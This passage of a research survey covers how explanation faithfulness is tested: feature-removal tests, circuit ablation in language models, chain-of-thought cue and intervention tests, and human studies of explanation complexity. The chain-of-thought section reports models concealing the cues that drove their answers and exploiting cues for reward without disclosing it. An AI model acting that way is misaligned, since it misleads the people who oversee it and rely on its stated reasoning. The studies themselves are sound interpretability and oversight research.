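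**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop. But the test now measures whether the remaining pixels contain the same information, rather than whether the original model used the removed ones. Suppose a loan model relies only on missed payments, and most people who miss payments also have court judgments for debt. A new model trained without missed payments can use the judgments and be almost as accurate, so an explanation that correctly identifies missed payments gets a poor score. ROAR also requires training many models.

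**Combining the two tests.** In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which made the ranking of six attribution methods more consistent across the replacement values they tested. *Back to the Baseline* repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 values and found that the combined ranking was still unstable. The results probably differ because Blücher and colleagues did not include values that remove a lot of information. The linear example shows why combining the tests cannot solve the problem in general. Both tests favour gradient times input when the replacement is zeros and the absolute gradient when it is noise, so the combined score does too.

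**Models that accept missing inputs.** Developers can train a model on inputs with missing parts, or design it so that parts can be left out. Vision transformers suit this approach because they can skip a patch. This is probably the cleanest solution for a new model, since inputs with missing parts become ordinary inputs. It does not help with an existing model that the tester cannot change, and retraining an existing model would produce a different one to explain.

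**Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues add a small correction to the model's output scores without changing the model. They train the correction to reproduce the model's original prediction when the input is altered, preferably with a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed. On brain scans, attributions from the corrected model had better sufficiency scores. However, the correction is trained to recover the original prediction even when the evidence for it has been removed, so some of the improvement may come from the correction favouring the original answer regardless of what is missing.

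For credit-denial notices, the purpose of the explanation favours replacing the removed parts with values from an applicant who only just qualified. Image classifiers rarely have such a natural point of comparison, so testers working with them should at least report whether their ranking holds across several replacement values.

### The same choice inside a model

Some researchers explain a model by finding a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually keep its components, ablate (remove) the rest and check whether the behaviour remains. In language models, these components include attention heads, which move information between words. Later parts of the network need some output from every head, so removing a head again means replacing its output. The main replacements are zero, the head's mean output over a set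 of inputs, and its output on a different input (resampling).

Suppose an attention head outputs 6 when the next word should be "Mary" and 4 when it should be "John". The mean, 5, signals to the rest of the network that a name comes next, and the difference of 1 above or below it signals which name. Replacing the output with zero removes both pieces of information, while replacing it with the mean removes only the information about which name. If the prompt calls for "Mary", replacing the output with one resampled from a John prompt gives 4, which is evidence for the wrong name. This head never produces 0 or 5 itself.

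The standard reference on this problem is Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit prefers "Mary" to "John" with how strongly the full model does:

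score = (Mary − John, circuit only) / (Mary − John, full model) × 100%

The circuit's discoverers had used mean outputs and reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that resampled outputs gave lower scores than mean outputs, and that replacing individual connections gave higher scores than replacing whole components. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

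Miller and colleagues then used tiny networks built from known programs, for which the correct circuit should have been beyond dispute. One network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by replacing its value with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is tested by resampling, which preserves it. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but only because earlier researchers had defined that circuit with zeros. When Miller and colleagues defined it with resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

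They conclude that whether a circuit is correct depends on how everything else is removed. In the GPT-2 example, replacing the removed parts with zero suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while replacing them with the mean suits one who wants only the choice between names. Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different things, as with disagreements between faithfulness criteria.

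Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that extreme values often come from how the score is defined rather than from a defective circuit. The score is a ratio, so it can become very large when the full model's preference is small. If the full model prefers "Mary" by only 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 1, the score is 10,000%.

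*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids an arbitrary value by replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, a method called *optimal ablation*. Any constant removes all the component's information about the current input, so the extra harm from a worse constant comes from misleading the rest of the network. Optimal ablation therefore separates this harm from the harm of losing information. However, the best constant can still preserve information that is the same for every input, such as the signal that a name comes next.

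### When the choice changes the conclusion

The replacement value matters a great deal in some circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 and hardly at all in others. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report a clear reversal in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a language model, Pythia-410M, prompts made of repeated letters and looked for the attention heads through which the number of each letter affected the model's preference between two answers. They compared their own method of selecting heads with a simpler one, using the same number of heads for each.

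| Order of the letters | Effect removed by zeros: new method | Effect removed by zeros: simpler method | Effect reproduced by means: new method | Effect reproduced by means: simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.906 | **0.920** | **0.974** | 0.960 |
| All Cs first | 0.655 | **0.704** | **0.759** | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 0.916 | **0.934** | **0.914** | 0.831 |
| Random | 0.866 | **0.895** | **0.823** | 0.716 |

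The simpler method always did better when the researchers set the heads to zero and measured how much of the effect disappeared, but the new method always did better when they inserted mean outputs from prompts with the opposite letter counts and measured how well this reproduced the effect. The new method was designed to do well on both measures together, so its advantage on the second measure is not surprising. Some of the gaps are small, and three of the four orders used a single fixed pair of prompts, so those three don't show how much the results would vary with other prompts.

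In another comparison, the replacement value changed the scores but not which method did better. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2, meaning heads that take over when others stop working. Removing one head at a time identified them with an accuracy of 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's new method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements. Removing heads one at a time works poorly because a backup head does little until the head it supports stops working.

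Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the replacement value made very little difference. They removed circuits for six tasks from five models, once by substituting zeros and once by substituting means. The two sets of accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and larger blocks. With both replacements, removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's circuit, which was their main finding about these circuits. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that replacing a few heads disabled a model's ability to learn a modified form of addition, and that the result was the same with zeros, means and values specific to each problem.

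The results probably differ because the researchers replaced different amounts of the network. Li and Subramani replaced a small circuit and left the rest alone, whereas Miller and colleagues kept a small circuit and replaced almost everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ran both kinds of test, using zeros as the replacement values. In one model, keeping only the least important heads sometimes scored higher than keeping only the circuit. Removing the circuit, as expected, did much more damage than removing the least important heads. But the amount replaced cannot fully explain the difference, because results also varied when researchers replaced backup heads one at a time.

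*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean replacement by arguing that unnatural values should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help, so a high score is fairly trustworthy. The unimportant heads that scored well suggest that replacement can also help, perhaps by silencing components that interfere, although that test used zeros and means may be safer. Either way, the paper includes the right check, which is to remove only the circuit in a separate test and confirm that performance collapses.

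A result that loses significance under a different replacement value may still be real. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether language models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. They took the connections that their search had selected for only one frequency range and measured whether adding them helped most in that range. Resampling gave a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. Zeros and means gave no significant advantage, and the researchers attribute the original result to resampling. But zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, where an advantage could hardly appear. With means, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 percentage points, larger than the 1.6 to 2.8 points with resampling but too variable to be significant. The means test therefore gives no reason to think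 that the advantage vanished.

Their study also shows that what counts as "removed" can matter more than the replacement value. Many tests keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, doing this for the connections shared by all the circuits raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

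### Right answers by the wrong route

Resampling can produce unnatural combinations of activations, although it seems safer than using zeros because every replacement comes from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The researchers found that several common ways of altering activations move them away from their natural distribution.

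Replacing a removed part is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. But if the change activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, the model may give the expected answer through that pathway, and the researcher will wrongly think the proposed mechanism is confirmed.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an altered run succeeds by the wrong route. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all normal test prompts. Switching these pathways off showed which altered runs depended on them. The distance from an altered activation to the nearest natural one, the same kind of measure as in *Back to the Baseline*, was almost useless for identifying wrong-route successes. On a task about pronouns, it did worse than chance in every model because the activations behind wrong-route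 successes tended to be closer to natural ones than those behind genuine successes. Keeping replacements close to natural values therefore does not guarantee a valid test.

Liu and Chen had more success by examining later neurons in the network. They repeated each altered run while holding those neurons within their normal ranges, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but often failed when only the combination of values was unusual.

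In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful alterations relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Liu and Chen trained a search for alterations that changed the verb, but barred it from using the part of the activations that normally carries this information. About 30% of the alterations that still succeeded depended on abnormal activity later in the network.

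## Tests of language models' stated reasoning

Researchers test the faithfulness of a language model's written reasoning in two main ways. In a cue test, they add something to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an intervention test, they cut or alter the reasoning without changing the question and check whether the answer changes.

### Cue tests

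Turpin and colleagues introduced cue tests in 2023. They planted misleading patterns and opinions in prompts and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In the usual version today, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the tester looks for the professor in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, calculates two rates:

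influence rate = runs that switch to the cue's answer / all runs with a cue

mention rate = switched runs whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / switched runs

Many papers, including Young's, call the mention rate "faithfulness". According to Young, Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The mention rate misses cues that only make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, and it includes some switches that would have happened without the cue. It also doesn't measure how often a model follows cues. In Young's data, Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the cue in 39.7% of its switches, the lowest rate of any model, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 68.3%. But Qwen3.5-27B switched its answer 1,308 times, compared with 612 for Seed-1.6-Flash, so it had more switches with no mention of the cue (about 415, compared with 369). Even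 a perfect mention rate would leave the rest of the reasoning untested, because the test checks only for the planted cue.

### Intervention tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out the standard interventions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. Both tests give a score called the area over the curve:

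area over the curve = 1 − share of answers that match the original, averaged over the points where the tester intervened

A score of 0 means changing the model's stated reasoning never changed its answer. A model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 0.44 on algebra problems but only 0.02 on easy school science questions when its reasoning was cut short. It scored 0.52 on the algebra problems and 0.07 on the science questions when mistakes were added to its reasoning.

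Two further tests altered the model's reasoning and measured the effect on accuracy. Replacing all the reasoning with dots made the model no more accurate than answering immediately, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the original wording did not contain hidden information that helped the model answer.

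Intervention tests, which alter a model's stated reasoning and check whether its answer changes, can't detect what the reasoning omits. If a professor's opinion in the prompt leads a model to write steps that support answer B, cutting those steps may well change the answer, so the reasoning scores as faithful even though it never mentions the professor. The tests can also score an accurate account as unfaithful. A model may work out the answer internally and then describe that process accurately, in which case cutting the description doesn't change the answer.

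An unchanged answer is also ambiguous when the tester adds a mistake, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these outcomes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Their main score is:

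error-following rate = continuations that reach a wrong answer / all continuations

A language model acting as a judge sorted the remaining continuations into those that ignored the mistake and those that corrected it. The share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four wordings of its instructions. The error-following rate is much more reliable, because two human annotators agreed, for each of 500 continuations, on whether it followed the error.

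### The type of cue

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. For each question, every cue pointed to the same wrong option. The table gives mention rates from two scoring methods. The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the answer depended on the cue. The keyword method counted any phrase associated with the cue as a mention and sent only texts without such a phrase to three judge models.

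| Cue | Switched answers | Mention rate, strict judge | Mention rate, keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

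Under the strict judge, models mentioned cues that exert social pressure least often and cues that involve breaking rules most often. Young had expected subtle cues, such as the attached data, to have the lowest mention rates. The cues produced different numbers of switches, so each rate comes from a different mix of models and questions. The strict judge's overall rate of 69.7% gives most weight to the cues that models followed most. It would be 63.3% if each type of cue counted equally.

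A model's ranking can also depend on the cue. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest mention rate overall, 84.9%, but mentioned its supposed earlier answer in only 16.7% of the cases where it switched to that answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue 96.4% of the time but the professor cue only 24.2%.

The wording of a cue may matter too. Young used more explicit cues than Chen and colleagues and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice their 39%. The judge's criteria also differed, and the model version may have as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

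### What counts as a mention

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young examines the gap between the scoring methods. The keyword method gave an overall mention rate of 82.6% on the same 10,276 switched answers for which the strict judge gave 69.7%. For the professor cue, 883 texts counted as mentions only under the keyword method and just 2 only under the strict judge. (The paper also reports 74.4% for keywords without any judge, but its breakdown by cue implies about 82%, so that figure is doubtful.)

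In a typical disputed text, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says it also arrives at B. The keyword method counts this as a mention, but the strict judge does not, because the model presents its analysis as independent. Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. Readers learn from the text that the cue was present, which may be enough to make them check the answer. But the model gave a different answer without the cue, so its analysis was probably not independent, and the text explains poorly why the answer changed.

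The choice of method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword method and seventh under the strict judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Some rules for what counts as acknowledgement are much looser. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counts phrases such as "note that" and "I see that", although they could appear in almost any reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts the word "consistent" as acknowledging a supposed earlier answer, but would not count a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable as mentioning the professor.

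The result also depends on which text the tester searches. Many models write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Lie to Me*, keyword searches found the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Difficulty and model size

The table shows how often three small models followed a planted error in Jia and Mu's experiments.

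| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the rate rises from the maths problems to the hard reasoning tasks. But Jia and Mu altered numbers in the maths problems and statements in the other two sets, so the type of error could have caused the difference. They therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. With altered numbers, the rate rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. With altered statements, it rose from 6.5% to 18.6%.

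They also attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty. That figure is less convincing because it relies on classing multi-step arithmetic as the hardest task, yet when statements were altered, Gemma followed fewer errors there than on most of BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU questions provide better evidence because they share one format and one set of alterations. Gemma's error-following rate on them ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. However, global facts mostly tests recall, so a model may follow an altered statement because it doesn't know the answer, rather than because it needs written steps to calculate one.

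In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They interrupted each model's reasoning at many points and forced it to answer, while a separate model judged from the same text which answer the reasoning had reached. On MMLU questions, the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the separate model could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the separate model's judgements improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.334 and 0.185.

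Model size seems to affect intervention tests mainly by changing how hard the task is for the model. Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where they controlled the difficulty, reasoning changed answers less often for larger models and for easier sums. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning on the eight tasks, so the smallest model usually didn't rely on it most.

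Cue tests show no such trend. The number of parameters a model uses at a time accounted for only 7% of the variation in mention rates between Young's 12 models, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Size may matter less in these tests because even a small model can use a professor's opinion without working out the answer itself.

### Training by reinforcement learning

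Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding them for good outputs, usually correct final answers. Studies have found conflicting effects on faithfulness, partly because they measure different things.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill followed few planted errors. It was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and Jia and Mu suggest that it had picked up a habit of checking its work. If so, its low error-following rate does not show that its answers are independent of its written reasoning, because written corrections are part of that reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how much answers depended on individual written steps. Dependence was 91–93% for DeepSeek-R1 on school maths, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, but models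 from different companies also differ in many other ways.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) makes a better comparison because it followed the same vision-language models through training. Faithfulness, as scored by a judge model, generally fell. Rewarding the models only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it helped keep the two in agreement, but in some settings training then collapsed onto shortcuts. A reward for correct answers gives a model no direct incentive to write reasoning that matches them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds separate rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that others can check.

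Results from cue tests are also mixed. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made models modestly more likely to mention cues before the gains levelled off. But models that learned to exploit cues for reward during training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on what developers reward.

### The length of the reasoning

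Longer reasoning has more room to mention a cue. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested eight methods of changing how Qwen3-4B reasons, four of them designed to make its reasoning more concise. The methods that produced longer reasoning tended to make the model more resistant to misleading cues and its reasoning easier to monitor. These are only eight data points from one small model, and the methods changed more than length.

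Comparisons that don't manipulate length have produced different results. Young found no consistent relation between length and mention rate across models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and had a mention rate of 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B wrote 3,818 and had a rate of 56.9%. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that reasoning which omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning which mentioned it. This correlation doesn't show that asking a model to write more would make it omit the cue more often, because hard questions could both lengthen the reasoning and make the model more likely to follow the cue.

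In an intervention test, the length of the reasoning and the position of the planted error affect the score. Across Jia and Mu's three sets of questions, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through its reasoning and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through. It followed 19.7% of errors when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when at least nine remained. Two studies that plant errors at different points could therefore get different scores from the same model.

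### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning often diverges from its real decision process. The paper objects to treating stated reasoning as a way to interpret models, a practice it found in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. A large part of the evidence for this view comes from cases where a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning gave only other grounds, which misleads readers about why the answer changed.

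Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the reasoning may be incomplete without being false. A short text cannot report everything that happens inside a network. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the texts behind switched answers left out the cue. They then applied intervention tests to those texts. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also separated two routes by which a cue could affect the answer, where *p* is the probability of the cue's answer:

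direct effect = *p*(question with cue, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, reasoning written with cue) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect of the professor cue was above zero for every model and dataset in the main experiments, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore carried part of the cue's influence rather than only justifying the answer afterwards. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a similar process, in which hidden information influences the choices a model makes while it writes a plausible argument.

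This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but not that it explains why the answer changed. Suppose a model refuses a loan because a note in the file says the branch manager expects a refusal, but its stated reasoning is a long passage about the applicant's card debt. That passage might still push the model towards refusal if it were pasted into a file without the note. But the applicant would be wrong to think that her card debt caused the original refusal.

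Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. If *n* samples switch to the cue's answer and *c* of them mention the cue, the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over questions

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor cue, one model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, which the researchers take as a sign of incomplete reporting. But the score rises with *k* whenever some samples mention the cue. A model that mentioned it in only one sample in ten would reach 0.81 at *k* = 16. The judge model may also have inflated the result. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it flagged only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, it flagged a mention in about one in ten texts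 that had none. The scores for two other cues stayed almost flat in the small models, so false mentions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Others defend stated reasoning, arguing that it is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) with 131 clues, ranging from plainly stated answers to puzzles. It used maths problems with whole-number answers that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also measured how confidently each model could solve each clue without writing anything.

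In METR's tests, how often models were faithful depended on the criterion. When their reasoning had to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. When their reasoning could either acknowledge the clue or show every major step of working it out, they were faithful more than 97% of the time if their confidence in the solution without written reasoning was 0.7 or lower. METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning. Because the models often ignored clues by default, METR used a special prompt to make them use the clues, which may have encouraged them to be open about doing so.

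In a 2026 replication of work by Emmons and colleagues, Dhoot tested 11 models with simple and complex cues. Models followed simple cues without disclosing them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers with no cue, and GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. For complex cues, the difference was at most 5 points. However, the judge required the reasoning to credit a simple cue, but checked whether it showed the working for a complex one. Some of the contrast may come from these different criteria, and some from models' inability or reluctance to decode the complex cues.

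Whether a model needs written reasoning to use a cue best explains both sets of findings. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so its reasoning can easily omit the professor. If the cue is a product of two large numbers, most models have to write out the multiplication, so the cue appears in their reasoning. The same factor explains why altering the reasoning rarely changes the answer to an easy question.

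The need for written reasoning does not fully explain concealment. Dhoot measured this need as a model's accuracy at decoding a cue with reasoning minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. Across the different kinds of complex cue, this measure had little or no relation to concealment, which never exceeded 30%, because models usually wrote out even the working they could have done silently. METR's stricter criterion also showed that a model may write out the working without saying where it came from. A loan model could use an applicant's postcode without any working, so reasoning that never mentions the postcode is weak evidence that the postcode played no part.

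## How complex the explanation is

A longer rationale usually gets better scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but a person has to read it. Experiments with people disagree about whether simpler explanations are more useful, partly because an explanation can be complex in several ways:

| Kind of complexity | Example of an increase in a loan explanation |
|---|---|
| Number of lines | Ten rules instead of two |
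| Length of each line | Five terms in each rule instead of two |
| Number of features | Eight facts about the applicant instead of two |
| Newly defined concepts | A rule that mentions "strained finances", with a separate line to define the term |
| Repeated terms | "Low income" in five rules instead of two |
| Length of prose | 150 words of text instead of 40 |
| Layout | One block of text instead of a diagram of the same steps |

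Reducing one kind of complexity can increase another. If several rules mention applicants with "a missed payment or a court judgment", a bank could define this once as a "bad record". Those rules would then be shorter, but readers would have to learn a new concept.

### Rules about aliens' food and medicine

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several of these kinds directly. Their explanations were decision sets, lists of rules that each give a condition and a result. One rule listed the foods an alien wants when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Half the experiments were about aliens' meals and half about their medicines, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a machine-learning system.

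Participants did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** choose a meal or medicine that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether changing one fact, such as the weather, would change whether the recommendation fits.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments on food and three matching ones on medicine. In each domain, the first experiment varied the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each result), the second varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and the third varied how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times). They recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in all. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent over five minutes on one question, which left 367.

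The table shows the estimated effect of each increase. The changes in odds come from converting the paper's regression coefficients.

| Increase | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine | Odds of a correct answer, food | Odds of a correct answer, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 | +1% | +3% |
| One more term in each result | 1.6 | 2.4 | −11% | −13% |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | −4% | −4% |
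| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 | −5% | +2% |

Lage and colleagues ran many tests, so they used a stricter threshold for significance. New concepts significantly increased response time in both the food and medicine settings. The number and length of lines did so in only one setting (the paper's text and table differ on which), and repetition did so in neither. No change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy.

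The gap between six seconds per new concept and one second per extra line is partly due to the study's design, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skim most of the extra lines.

Naming the concepts also slowed people down, by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 seconds in the medicine experiment. The researchers had expected names to save time compared with writing out the full condition wherever it applied. The definitions added three lines on average, which would account for only about three seconds of the delay. The alien concepts were new to everyone, so participants had to find each definition and then the rule that used it. Familiar names, by contrast, can reduce the load on memory, as when someone remembers the letters CIAFBINSA as CIA, FBI and NSA.

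Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version that used only the verification task. New concepts and extra lines slowed people much more than repeated terms did.

### Why complexity changed speed but not accuracy

Lage and colleagues set no time limit and told participants to put accuracy before speed, so someone with a difficult rule set could keep reading until they were sure of the answer. Suppose a loan officer needs 20 seconds to check a decision against a short list of rules and 40 seconds with a long one. Without a time limit, she gets both right, and the long list only slows her down. If she has 30 seconds for each, she has to guess on the long list and her accuracy falls.

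The pilot studies support this explanation. When Lage and colleagues set a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people answered as time ran out rather than leave the question unanswered. They expect that with a limit, complexity would affect accuracy instead of response time, but their main experiments did not test this.

Accuracy had room to fall, since in the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were only about a fifth (food) or a quarter (medicine) of those for a simulation question. Complexity may also have reduced accuracy. Going from two terms to five in each result lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about a third in both settings, though neither effect passed the stricter significance threshold.

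Whether complexity seems to matter can therefore depend on the outcome measured. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have found no clear reason to simplify the rules and would have missed the strong reason to avoid new concepts, which was the time they added. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for persuasiveness rather than length, with persuasive explanations making people slower but not changing their average accuracy.

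### Seeing how a model calculates apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was:

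price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with minor exceptions, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then estimated the price themselves. The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole United States.

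The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, as the researchers expected. But people followed it only about as closely as the hidden eight-feature model, although the researchers had expected them to follow it more closely. Doing so would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

To test whether people could catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued the apartment at about $1.5 million because it counted each bathroom toward the price without considering the number of bedrooms. People who could see the calculation corrected this overestimate less than people who could not.

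The table gives approximate effect sizes, calculated from the paper's test statistics. Each is a standardised mean difference, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Comparison | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Visible two-feature model against the other three | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not tested | not tested |
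| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant | 0.09, not significant | not tested |
| Correcting the large mistake | Visible models against hidden models | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01, not significant | 0.37 worse |

The benefit for prediction was large, while the harm to error correction was small to moderate. Whether seeing the calculation helped or hurt prediction also depended on the number of features. With two features, it reduced people's errors by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. With eight, it increased them by about 0.2 and 0.3. People can manage two multiplications in their heads, but eight are probably too many, and the extra numbers may distract them from what they have learned from earlier examples.

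Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes mainly to information overload, suggesting that people who are busy with the model's numbers overlook the odd combination of rooms. The third experiment fits this account. Participants had already looked at the rooms to estimate every apartment's price before seeing the model, and the model's visibility then did no harm. However, in the first two experiments, guessing the model's prediction may also have influenced participants' own price estimates.

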